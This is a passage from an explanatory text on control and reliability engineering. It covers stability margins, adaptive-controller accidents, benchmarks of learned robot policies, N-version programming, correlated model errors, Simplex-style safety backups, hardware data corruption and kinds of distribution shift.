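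A version of the same law for processes that move in steps applies to the warehouse arm without a delay. Suppose something shakes the arm's mounting. With g = 1, the controller removes most of any slow drift, but if the shaking reverses at every step, each correction arrives as the push changes direction, and the swing doubles. The controller reduces shaking whose cycle is longer than six steps and amplifies shaking whose cycle is shorter. With g = 0.5, the worst amplification is only 1.33, but about twice as much of a slow drift remains. If measurements also arrive one step late, the worst amplification rises to 2.2.

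In the printed version of a 1989 lecture, Stein (2003) compares a control engineer to a ditch digger who can move dirt but never get rid of it. All the dirt has to fit within what he calls the available bandwidth, the range of frequencies over which the loop can be kept close to its design. Some theorists had replied that an engineer can spread the dirt so thinly over infinitely many high frequencies that nobody would notice. Stein answers that this requires knowing precisely how the process responds at all those frequencies, which is impossible for any physical machine.

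His main example is the X-29, a research aeroplane with forward-swept wings that was unstable by design. Below the speed of sound, a small error in the angle of its nose could grow at a rate of p = 6 per second, doubling about every 0.12 seconds. Stein likens flying it by hand to balancing a one-foot stick. The fuselage bent and the computers took their samples in such a way that the available bandwidth, Ωₐ, was only about 40 radians per second. The engineers wanted good control up to Ω₁ = 3 radians per second. If the unavoidable amplification is spread as evenly as possible, its level is

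exp((πp + Ω₁)/Ωₐ) = exp(21.8/40),

or about 1.7. That corresponds to a phase margin of roughly 35 degrees, and the military specification asked for 45. Several teams had worked on the design with the latest optimisation software, and they discovered only late in the process that no controller could meet the specification. The X-29 flew because the authorities relaxed the rule. A few lines of arithmetic at the start would have told everyone that the trouble lay in the airframe and the hardware. Stein suggests a rule of thumb for later aircraft: the available bandwidth should be at least ten times p.

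Margins of this kind also assume that the machine can carry out the controller's commands, but every actuator has a top speed. In Stein's simulation of the X-29, small commands produced a large overshoot that settled, but once the control surfaces reached their top speed, a slightly larger command made the aircraft diverge. He suspected a similar cause for the crash of a Gripen fighter prototype in February 1989. The official findings were not yet out when he spoke, but press reports blamed control laws that became unstable when the surfaces could not move fast enough.

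### Controllers that retune themselves

A fixed controller has to be slow enough for the most difficult process in its set, even when it is controlling an easy one. An adaptive controller avoids this by changing its own gains as it runs. The idea appealed to aircraft designers in the 1950s because an aeroplane's response to its control surfaces changes greatly with speed and height.

One of the three X-15 rocket planes, which NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96. As Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky describe in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, the controller monitored its own output at the frequencies where instability would first appear. It lowered the gains when the oscillation there exceeded a threshold and raised them when it was below. Pilots generally rated this aircraft as highly as the other two or higher, especially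 during re-entry. But the rule keeps the gains close to the highest value at which the loop is stable. In the delayed arm, it would push g towards 1, where no margin is left.

On 15 November 1967, the X-15 fitted with the MH-96 adaptive controller broke up, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. In 2014 it was still the only aerospace accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system, according to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014). The accident is therefore the standard warning against such controllers, but according to the record, the MH-96 was only partly to blame.

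*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives the fullest timeline. One minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of a wing-tip experiment began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Management had not required tests of such equipment under flight conditions. Adams reported malfunction lights, and the data reaching the ground became erratic, but the flight controller kept assuring him that he was in good shape. The aircraft drifted off its heading while he flew by an instrument whose two display modes he seems to have confused. It then went into a spin near Mach 5. About half a minute after Adams reported the spin, the aircraft came out of it into an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation that drove the control surfaces back and forth at their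 top speed. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after that.

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft. They also list two faults of the controller among the contributing factors. Engineers knew it tended to oscillate near its maximum gain, and its design allowed an internal failure to interfere with the pilot's control. They do not blame the controller for the electrical disturbance, the confusing display or the silence from the ground. They think ground control could very probably have saved the flight by calling off the mission. They also think the oscillation would probably not have occurred if Adams had switched the MH-96 off when he changed to manual control, as he was supposed to.

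The oscillation was also predictable. NASA (2015) reports that engineers explained it with describing-function analysis, an early twentieth-century pencil-and-paper method for finding when a control loop with limits on its movement will oscillate. Jeb Orr, one of the reviewers, warned that designers who relied on simulation alone might have missed the oscillation.

Dydek and colleagues simulated the X-15 and its MH-96 controller, representing the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The MH-96 lost the simulated aircraft, while a modern adaptive controller with a proof of stability recovered and completed the manoeuvre. They conclude that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with such a controller, which goes further than their evidence. They chose the 80% loss to stand in for the disturbance, and the simulation did not reproduce the excessive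 wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin. A better controller might have coped with weak control surfaces, but it would not have corrected Adams's misreading of his instruments or made ground control abort the flight.

By about 1980 theorists had proved that several newer adaptive methods were stable. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) showed how much these proofs depended on their assumptions. One assumption was that the designer knows the basic form of the process exactly, including how it responds to very fast signals. Real processes always have some fast behaviour, such as bending, that the model leaves out.

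In these methods, the controller changes a gain at a rate proportional to the error multiplied by another signal in the loop. Suppose that signal is 1 + sin ωt and the controller can't remove an error of a·sin ωt. Their product is a·sin ωt + a·sin² ωt. The first term averages zero over a cycle, but the second averages a/2, so the gain rises at an average rate proportional to a/2 for as long as the error lasts. It can eventually become high enough for the neglected fast behaviour to make the loop unstable. The adapting block has infinite gain, so the small-gain condition cannot hold for any Δ, however small.

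An error like this can come from a command at a frequency where the real process cannot follow the model. Rohrs and colleagues found that a disturbance of any frequency, even a constant one, could have the same effect. They give the 60-hertz hum of the mains as an example of a disturbance that no machine can escape. They supported their argument with simulations and concluded that engineers could not use the algorithms with confidence as published. They left open how far working adaptive systems differed from the published ones. They also noted that a command that varies enough can keep the adaptation in check, but the modelling error this allows for may be extremely small.

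Theorists responded with modifications to adaptive control, which the IEEE Control Systems Society's timeline of the field (2021) places between Rohrs's example and later adaptive controllers with guaranteed margins. Typical modifications stop the adaptation when the error is small, let the gains return slowly to their starting values, or set hard limits on the gains. NASA chose a restrained version for its Space Launch System rocket. The main controller is conventional, with fixed gains. An adaptive part raises the overall gain when the rocket strays too far from its course and lowers it when unwanted oscillations appear, and its designers tied its behaviour to the classical stability margins. In 2013 NASA tested the software on an F/A-18 jet over more than 100 simulated rocket trajectories. This design gives up much of the benefit originally expected from adaptive control, but engineers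 can calculate its stability margin.

### Controllers that learn

A learned controller, which robotics researchers call a policy, is usually a neural network that turns measurements or camera images directly into actions. Developers train it on demonstrations or by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that get a high score. Such a policy usually comes without a margin because it has no single g to compare with a limit, and if its input is a camera image, nobody has an equation for how the next image depends on the last action.

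The most common remedy is randomised training. Developers train the controller in a simulator and vary the weight of objects, the friction, the delays and the lighting between runs, hoping that the real machine will fall within the range. The method needs no theory of the process, but it protects only against what the developers chose to vary, and it normally rewards the controller for its average performance across runs. Suppose 99 simulated arms in 100 have b = 1, the last has b = 3, and there is no delay. A run succeeds if the joint's distance from its target falls to 1% of the starting distance or less within three steps. A controller with g = 1 succeeds in 99% of runs, and no other fixed g does better, but it doubles the error at each step on the arm with b = 3.

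Robust reinforcement learning instead trains for the worst process in the set, often by having a second program choose the most harmful disturbances. In the example, this gives g = 0.5, which halves the error at every step on both kinds of arm. But 12.5% of the distance remains after three steps, so this controller misses the deadline in every run. Whether it is better depends on what happens when an arm swings out of control, which the success rate doesn't measure.

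A third approach is to look for a proof after training. A Lyapunov function assigns a number V to every state of the system, zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If V falls at every step, the system must approach the target. For the arm without a delay, V = x² works, because each step multiplies it by (1 − bg)², which is below 1 exactly when bg lies between 0 and 2. With the delay, the state includes the previous distance as well. For b = 1 and g = 0.5 a suitable function is

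V = x(k)² − x(k)·x(k−1) + 0.5·x(k−1)²,

which halves at every step. Along the sequence given earlier its values are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, even at moments when the distance itself is growing.

For a neural network controller, developers can train a second network to represent V and then use a verification program to check that V falls throughout a region. Checking a sample of states is not enough, because V may fail to fall at a state between them. The resulting certificate is much stronger evidence than a good test score, but it holds only inside the region and only for the process model used in verification. Such a model is rarely available for policies that work from camera images and written instructions, so testing is the main source of evidence for them.

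### Seventeen robot policies under disturbance

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark from researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology and four other universities, tests 17 such policies. It extends LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a book in a rack or cream cheese in a basket. Many policies now score close to 100% on the original tasks, but the researchers noticed that some policies kept making the same grasping movement after the object had been replaced or removed. Some moved almost the same way when the instruction was meaningless, or reached for the place where an object had usually stood in training. The researchers caution that this behaviour alone does not prove memorisation.

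For the main test they reserved 8 of the 40 tasks. They defined 22 shifts that someone sets before the run, such as a displaced camera or a narrower opening, and 20 that strike during it, such as a moved target or a dropped object. Without any shift, the policies succeeded in 63.8% to 98.5% of runs. Shifts during the run lowered success by 26.5 percentage points on average, and by between 16.7 and 32.5 points for individual policies. Shifts set beforehand cost more, about 32 points on average. These are the results for six of the policies:

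| Policy | No shift | Shift before the run | Shift during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 58.9% | 64.6% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| π0 | 63.8% | 38.6% | 35.3% |

Among the remaining models, scores under nominal conditions poorly predicted the ranking under shifts. FastWAM beat π0.5 by 4.5 points under nominal conditions but lost to it by almost 4 points when something changed during the run.

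The most damaging category resembles the case of the delayed arm. It is a lasting change in timing, either a fixed delay, a different control rate or a change in how many actions the robot carries out before it plans again. Fifteen of the 17 policies succeeded in 5% of runs or fewer, while X-VLA succeeded in 72% and LingBot-VA in 87%. Short delays during a run did far less harm. The results are consistent with most of these policies having almost no margin for delay, but success rates alone don't show whether an arm oscillated or ran out of time.

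Another experiment asked whether policies make use of what they see after a disturbance. The researchers froze the camera image just before the disturbance, for one eighth of the steps that a normal run takes, and compared the results with those from a live image. Their feedback measure is

G = (S₁,live − S₁,frozen) − (S₀,live − S₀,frozen),

where S₁ is the success rate with the disturbance and S₀ the rate without it. The average of G was negative for all five policies in this experiment, from −4.1 to −19.8 points. It would be easy to read this as evidence that fresh images do harm. A negative G means only that they help less during a disturbance than they do in a normal run. When the target moved, for example, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 5.4% of runs with a live image and never with a frozen one, so the live image helped. But in undisturbed runs the live image was worth 51.5 points, and G came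 out at −46.1. A policy that almost always fails has very little left to lose when its camera freezes.

The success rates are more informative than G. After the robot dropped an object, π0.5 succeeded in 65% of runs with a live image and 19% with a frozen one, so it was clearly using the live image. When an obstacle appeared in the robot's path, π0.5 succeeded in only 21% of runs with a live image but 41% with a frozen one, and three of the other four policies also did better with a frozen image. The live image made performance worse in those cases, perhaps because the obstacle made the scene unlike anything in training.

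Looking more often did not reliably help either. These policies plan a series of actions at once and carry out some of them before they look again. Across five kinds of disturbance, average success rose from 21.6% to 24.1% when the robot looked again halfway through each series, but fell to 19.2% when it looked again after an eighth. Pausing after the disturbance helped much more, raising success by 19 to 28 percentage points for four of the five policies, though it lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success by 16 points. With a pause, the four did almost as well as in undisturbed runs, whatever the kind of disturbance. Many of the disturbances may have ended by the time the robot moved again, in which case the result is weak evidence that pausing helps with disturbances that last.

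The researchers also combined shifts. A tighter opening and a change of colour each left success rates of about 70% or more, but together they reduced all five policies to between 9% and 13%. The researchers take this as a sign that robustness to single shifts does not add up. They may be right, but all five policies ended up oddly close to 12.5%, which is exactly one task in eight. The combination may have made the other seven tasks impossible. The researchers describe human checks only for the single shifts, and some other combinations did little damage.

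Training on disturbed examples produced the clearest gains. Further training of π0.5 on 800 demonstrations with shifts and 800 without raised its average success on the reserved tasks from 47.9% to 70.1% across five families of shifts. Success rose from 19.8% to 96.3% with obstacles, but only from 8.1% to 20.8% with a displaced camera. The test used the same kinds of shifts as the training, and the 800 ordinary demonstrations came from all 40 tasks, including the reserved ones. The policy had therefore learned to handle familiar kinds of disturbances in tasks it had already seen. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* also warns that the original policies may have seen the reserved tasks in their earlier training.

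The benchmark runs entirely in simulation and keeps mass, friction, stiffness and damping fixed. These quantities determine b for a real arm. So none of the 42 shifts tests whether a policy stays stable when the parcel is heavier than the ones it was trained on.

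## How a system keeps working after a part has failed

A stability margin allows for a motor that is stronger than modelled, but not for one that has stopped. Engineers have to decide in advance what the rest of the system should do when a part fails. A fail-safe system stops in a harmless state, a fail-operational system carries on as before, and a system that degrades gracefully carries on but does less.

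A lift can be fail-safe because if its speed sensor fails, the brakes hold it in place and the passengers are delayed but unhurt. An airliner cannot stop safely at cruising height, so its essential flight controls have to keep working until it lands. A warehouse arm that loses one of its two cameras could degrade gracefully by lifting boxes at half speed and leaving the bags to a person. For a driverless car, the right choice depends on the place, since stopping is fine in a car park but dangerous in a motorway lane. Stopping is also a poor choice if the car then needs help from people who are already overloaded, as in San Francisco.

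The choice also affects how many spare parts the system needs. Two computers that compare their answers can reveal that one is wrong, but not which one. That is enough if the system can do without both. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two such systems. Swedish State Railways controlled signals around Gothenburg with two separately written programs, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. The Airbus A310 also had two programs for its slats and flaps, the surfaces that extend from the wings for take-off and landing. This system was fail-safe and disconnected itself if the programs' outputs differed by too much. The aircraft as a whole degraded gracefully, because backup procedures allowed the crew to land safely.

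### Three units and a vote

A system that has to carry on needs at least three units, so that two can outvote the third. Suppose each gives a wrong output with probability p = 0.001. The vote fails if two or three of them are wrong, which has the probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.000003,

or about 3 in a million, compared with 1,000 in a million for a single unit.

Voting helps only if the units are fairly reliable. With p = 0.5 the formula gives 0.5, so the extra units add nothing. If units break down at a constant rate and nobody replaces them, a trio lasts on average only five-sixths as long as a single unit, because it needs two working units. The part that counts the votes can also fail. If it fails once in 100,000 cases, the whole system fails about 13 times in a million, and the vote counter causes most of those failures.

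The calculation also assumes that the units fail independently, meaning that one unit's failure doesn't make another's more likely. Suppose that one failure in twenty comes from something that disables all three units, such as the failure of a shared power supply. Those common-cause failures alone would occur 50 times in a million, and adding a fourth and fifth unit on the same supply would not prevent any of them. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

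### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Identical copies of a program contain identical mistakes, so voting among them doesn't protect against bugs. N-version programming is meant to solve this by having different people write each version from the same specification. Knight and Leveson tested whether versions written this way fail independently.

Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the screening would not filter out shared mistakes. The researchers ran every version on the same million test cases and counted a failure whenever any of the version's 241 outputs for a case differed from those of a trusted reference program.

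The individual versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures would have produced about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In two cases, eight versions failed at once. About half of the faults appeared in more than one version, and these shared faults occurred in versions from both universities. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not when a computer rounds the numbers.

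Voting is still useful, as Knight and Leveson themselves pointed out, and their table of joint failures can be used to calculate how much it would have helped. If a vote counts as wrong when at least two of its three versions fail, the average trio drawn from the 27 versions is wrong in about 37 cases in a million, compared with 702 for the average single version. Voting therefore reduces failures by a factor of 19. But if the versions had failed independently, the trio would have been wrong in only about one case in a million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate more than thirtyfold.

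The original experiment used student programmers and a single task, and the programs had at most about a thousand lines. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated it with AI programmers. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 versions, of which 48 passed the screening. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if the failures were independent. Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

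Voting removed most of the mistakes that one version made alone, but not a mistake that many versions shared. The worst version failed 10,469 times, but no trio that included it failed more than 419 times, because the other two members usually outvoted it. About a third of all trios failed at least once, and these averaged about 416 failures, almost the maximum. Many versions had made the same mistake. When checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they tested the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller one can enclose them if the triangle is flat enough. Using different programming languages did not prevent this mistake either. Of the 146 pairs of versions in different languages where both had failed at least once, 81 had failed on exactly the same inputs.

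Aircraft software needs far lower failure rates than these. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argued that no experiment can justify the assumption that programs fail independently at such low rates. If two programs fail together once in a billion hours, a tester would have to run them for more than 100,000 years on average to see it happen once.

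### Models that make the same mistakes

Models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, and most measurements of this overlap come from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. The overlap was larger for more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. Some of it must occur because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Whatever the cause, a voting system gives no warning when its members agree on the same error.

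A formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, shows how much this matters. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both are wrong with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With both error rates at 0.001 and no correlation, this is 1 in a million. With ρ = 0.26, a value that Gorbett and colleagues measured between models from different families, it is 261 in a million. For three such models, the probability that a vote fails is then somewhere between 261 and 782 in a million, instead of 3. (They measured ρ on models that made far more errors than this, so the numbers are only an illustration.)

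Choosing models from different developers did little to reduce shared errors in experiments that tested whether pairs of models accept the same false statement. With simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share depends on each model's accuracy as well as the correlation, and a more different partner may also be less accurate.

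The range from 261 to 782 is so wide because correlations between pairs don't determine how often all three models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured joint failure directly. On 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models in the study were wrong on the same 17, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. No vote among all or some of these models could have scored above 94.8%. The 5.2% rate is uncertain because it is based on only 17 failures, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%.

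Voting can do worse than a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best model alone answered 90.5%. The study attributes this to shared errors, since models that failed on a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. The gap alone does not show that errors were shared, because a vote that includes poor models can lose to the best model even if their errors are independent.

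In the warehouse, three camera models trained on the same images would probably all misread a parcel in reflective film. A scale under the belt is more likely to expose the mistake than a fourth camera model. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes the same argument for autonomous machines in general and recommends backups that use different algorithms or different kinds of sensor.

### A learned controller with a trusted backup

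The Simplex architecture takes this idea further by using a backup that is much simpler than the part it protects. Crenshaw (2008) traces its general form to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". It suits learned controllers because nobody has to prove anything about the neural network. Following the version in Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, it works like this:

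1. The learned controller proposes an action, such as a speed.
2. A monitor, which is an ordinary program, checks whether the machine is still in a state from which the backup could keep it safe.
3. If so, the action goes to the motors. If not, the monitor disconnects the learned controller and connects the backup.
4. The backup, a simple controller that engineers have verified, stops the machine or holds it steady.
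5. The monitor returns control to the learned controller once it is safe to do so, or once a person has confirmed it.

The backup only has to keep the machine safe or make it safe again. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that it doesn't need to be able to do the machine's job. The difficult part is the switching rule, because the monitor must act while the backup can still succeed. For simple machines, engineers can use a Lyapunov function to calculate the states from which the backup will bring the machine back to safety, as Nesti and colleagues did for a pendulum that a motor balances upright.

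They also tested a rover driven along a corridor by a small neural network. The monitor used only a laser distance sensor. As the rover approached an obstacle, the backup first limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stopped it until a person gave permission to continue. The rover stopped in time when they drove it at a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 metres per second. When they threw a cardboard box into its path, the stop command came within a tenth of a second. But they set the speed limits by experiment, to suit the slippery floor of that corridor.

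The rule for a road vehicle shows why such details matter. A vehicle that travels at speed v, takes t seconds to start braking and then slows at a constant rate a needs a distance of

d = vt + v²/(2a)

to stop. At 15 m/s (54 km/h) with a delay of 0.5 seconds, it covers 7.5 metres before the brakes act. On a dry road, braking at 6 m/s², it needs another 18.75 metres, or 26.25 in total. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup before a stationary obstacle is closer than that. If it checks only every tenth of a second, and the half-second doesn't include that wait, it needs to add another 1.5 metres.

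On a wet road where it can brake at only 3 m/s², the vehicle needs 45 metres to stop. A monitor still set for a dry road will let the learned controller keep driving until 26.25 metres remain, and the vehicle will then hit the obstacle at 10.6 m/s, or 38 km/h. This can happen even when every part works as designed, because the guarantee applied only to a dry road.

If the monitor always assumed a deceleration of 3 m/s², it would interrupt the learned controller far too early on dry roads. It is better to estimate the grip while driving and limit the speed accordingly. At about 11 m/s, the vehicle can stop within 26.25 metres even on the wet road. The guarantee then depends on the grip estimate, so the estimate needs as much checking as the brakes.

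### Errors in the hardware that runs the model

Monitors and models both run on computers that occasionally calculate wrongly. A computer stores each of a model's numbers as a row of bits, and a stray particle or a worn circuit can flip one of them, with an effect that depends on which bit it is. In the common float16 format, five of the 16 bits set the size of the number as a power of two, and ten set its finer digits. Flipping the lowest digit bit turns 0.5 into about 0.5005, while flipping the highest size bit turns it into 32,768. The bfloat16 format uses eight bits for the size, so flipping the highest one turns 0.5 into a number with 39 digits.

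Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped one bit per run in three language models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Average accuracy on a task fell by at most about five percentage points. Most flips had little effect because later layers diluted the error, and flips in the last three or four layers did more harm. But flipping the highest of the bits that set a number's size reduced one model's accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions from 84% to 63%.

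These losses apply only to runs in which a flip happened. In normal use flips are rare, so average accuracy barely changes, but a user who gets a wrong answer caused by a flip has no warning. Real faults may also be worse than the simulated ones. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated defects in the circuits of a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models, and found that single-bit flips were only a minority of the resulting bit-flip errors.

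Checks that take little computation can catch many of these errors. Huang and colleagues had the model generate the first piece of its answer twice and start again if the two differed. This detected 82% of the harmful faults and delayed the start of the answer by about 3%. They also used checksums. A model spends most of its time multiplying tables of numbers, and adding up the rows of the input table before multiplying should give the same result as multiplying first and then adding up the rows of the output. Checking just under a third of the multiplication work this way recovered 80% to 90% of the lost accuracy.

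Unlike stray particles, defective chips can cause the same problem again and again. Engineers call the result silent data corruption, because the computer reports no fault. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines defective GPUs found in the production training of language models. Repeating a calculation on the same chip is a weak check for a lasting defect, because the second result may contain the same error, so it is better to repeat the calculation on a different chip.

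Such errors are rare for one chip but not for a data centre. A detection system described in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* found 18 incidents in 35 million hours of GPU time and slowed the work by less than 1%. That is one incident in about 220 years for a single GPU, or one every eight days for a cluster of 10,000, not counting any errors the system missed. During training, the main difficulty is detecting the error. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) reports that recomputing the latest training step can effectively limit the damage, although its experiments used only one GPU.

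### The A320 recall of November 2025

Corrupted data also led to one of the largest recalls in aviation, though the computer involved ran conventional flight-control software, not a trained model. On 28 November 2025, Airbus (2025) said its analysis of a recent event had shown that intense solar radiation "may corrupt" data critical to the flight controls of A320-family aircraft. It asked airlines to install software or hardware protection immediately. According to Clyde & Co's *Airbus safety issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption* (2025), the event took place in October, when a JetBlue aircraft pitched down to a limited extent without being commanded to, with the autopilot engaged throughout.

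The European Union Aviation Safety Agency made the fix compulsory. Its emergency directive concerned one model of the computer that controls the elevators and ailerons, which pitch and roll the aircraft. AirlineGeeks' *A320 Fleet Hit With Emergency Flight-Control Directive* reports that the agency wanted to prevent elevator movements that no pilot had commanded and that could exceed the aircraft's structural limits. According to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*, about 6,000 aircraft were affected, and airlines had to fit a serviceable computer before the first flight on 30 November.

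Airbus said that solar radiation can corrupt the data, but it did not say that radiation had caused the October event, although many reports said or implied this. The recall made sense either way. Every affected aircraft had the same weakness, so a single event was a reason to act on thousands of them.

### What a fallback costs

Every backup, monitor and vote counter is another part that can fail, and switching between them can go wrong too. Alderson and Doyle warned about this fragility. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that their design adds considerable complexity. They had to divide the rover's sensors and processors between two isolated systems, and they warn that switching between two controllers can make a machine unstable, even if each works well alone. For example, if a monitor hands control back as soon as a car has slowed a little, the learned controller may speed up again at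 once, and the car will lurch as control passes back and forth. The usual remedy is to hand back control only when the car is considerably farther from danger than it was when the backup took over.

*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* summarises Sha's reply that reliability comes from a simple and reliable core, not from the amount of diversity. A backup that only brakes is small enough for engineers to check thoroughly, unlike the network it protects. The argument is convincing about the backup's own reliability, but it doesn't cover the harm that a working backup can do by taking over unnecessarily.

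Whether a fallback is worthwhile can be estimated. Let D be how often the learned controller does something dangerous, q the share of those cases that the fallback misses, F how often the fallback takes over needlessly, and s the chance that a needless takeover does harm. The fallback reduces harm if

qD + sF < D.

Suppose that in 1,000 hours the controller would cause one harmful event, and the fallback misses 1% of such cases but takes over needlessly 100 times. On an empty test track, where a needless stop does harm once in 100,000 times, the fallback reduces harmful events from 1 to about 0.011. On a motorway, where a sudden stop might do harm once in 50 times, it increases them to about 2. The fallback would be worse than none there, and the engineers would need fewer false alarms or a gentler takeover, such as slowing down and pulling over.

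A fallback can also break without anyone noticing, since it is idle most of the time. If it fails once every ten years on average and someone tests it once a year, each defect goes unnoticed for about six months, so the fallback is out of order about 5% of the time. In the example, this downtime would raise the share of dangerous cases it misses from 1% to about 6%. Monthly tests would reduce the time out of order to about 0.4%.

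## The kinds of distribution shift

A trained model can start to fail even when every sensor, chip and backup around it works. One reason is distribution shift, a difference between the data its developers trained it on and the data it receives in use. Let x be an input, such as an image of a parcel, and y the right answer, such as "box" or "bag". The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of input and answer in the training data, and Q(x, y) gives the same for the data in use. Distribution shift means that Q(x, y) ≠ P(x, y).

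A lower score on a new batch of data can be due to chance rather than a shift. If a parcel model with 95% accuracy gets 92% of one day's 200 parcels right, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, and a drop that large will happen by chance every few weeks. The same drop across 10,000 parcels would be very strong evidence that something had changed, because sampling noise shrinks as the sample grows.

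### Inputs, answers and the link between them

Any joint distribution can be split in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y).

Here P(y | x) is the probability of each answer given the input, and P(x | y) is the probability of each input given the answer. Researchers sort shifts by which of these factors change.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but P(y | x) stays the same. If the warehouse replaces its lamps, the images look different, but the correct label for a box is still "box".

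In label shift, the frequency of the labels changes but P(x | y) stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) gives the example of a pneumonia predictor trained in August and used during a later outbreak. The disease causes the same symptoms as before, but more patients have it, so a cough is a stronger sign of pneumonia and P(y | x) changes.

In concept shift, the link between input and answer changes. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of sorting articles into local and world news, where the right answer for the same article depends on where the newspaper is. The link can also change over time. In *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) mention that a language model trained before 2023 may still name Paris Saint-Germain as Lionel Messi's team, although he now plays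 for Inter Miami.

Many authors define concept shift as any change in P(y | x), but label shift usually changes P(y | x) too. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) avoids the overlap by requiring P(x | y) to change as well.

Cause and effect can suggest which kind of shift to expect. Diseases cause symptoms, so label shift is a natural assumption when a disease spreads. Cold and damp cause ice on roads, so a model that predicts ice from the weather is more likely to meet covariate shift. A harsh winter brings more cold nights, but each cold night affects the road as it did before.

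Covariate shift and concept shift cannot be told apart for inputs that never occurred in training. If no training image showed reflective film, P(y | x) has no old value for a film-wrapped parcel, so nobody can say whether it has changed. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) avoids this problem by using optimal transport, which matches one population to another so that the total distance between matched items is as small as possible. The method pairs old inputs with nearby new ones and compares the answers within each pair, so the result depends on how distance is defined.

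### A sepsis alarm in April 2020

Real shifts often mix these kinds. The University of Michigan's hospital used a model from the health-record software company Epic Systems to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, a few weeks after its first Covid-19 patient, the hospital switched the alerts off because nurses had reported getting too many. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes the problem to a change in the hospital's patients, which is covariate shift. It adds that the pandemic altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which is concept shift.

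Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) found in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* that the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21% between three weeks before the first Covid-19 case and three weeks after it, while the number of patients fell by 35%. Cancelled operations explain part of the rise, because they removed relatively healthy people from the wards. But if the hospitals had only lost patients who never set off an alert, the share would have risen to about 14% and the number of alerts would have stayed the same. The number of alerts rose by 43%, so the model must have rated the remaining and newly admitted patients as sicker.

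These counts are good evidence that the inputs changed, but they are not evidence for or against concept shift, because the model computes its alerts from the inputs alone and Wong and colleagues did not measure how many alerts were right. Finlayson's explanation is medically plausible, since Covid-19 causes fever without a bacterial infection, but testing it would require the patients' diagnoses.

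### When accuracy holds and most alarms are wrong

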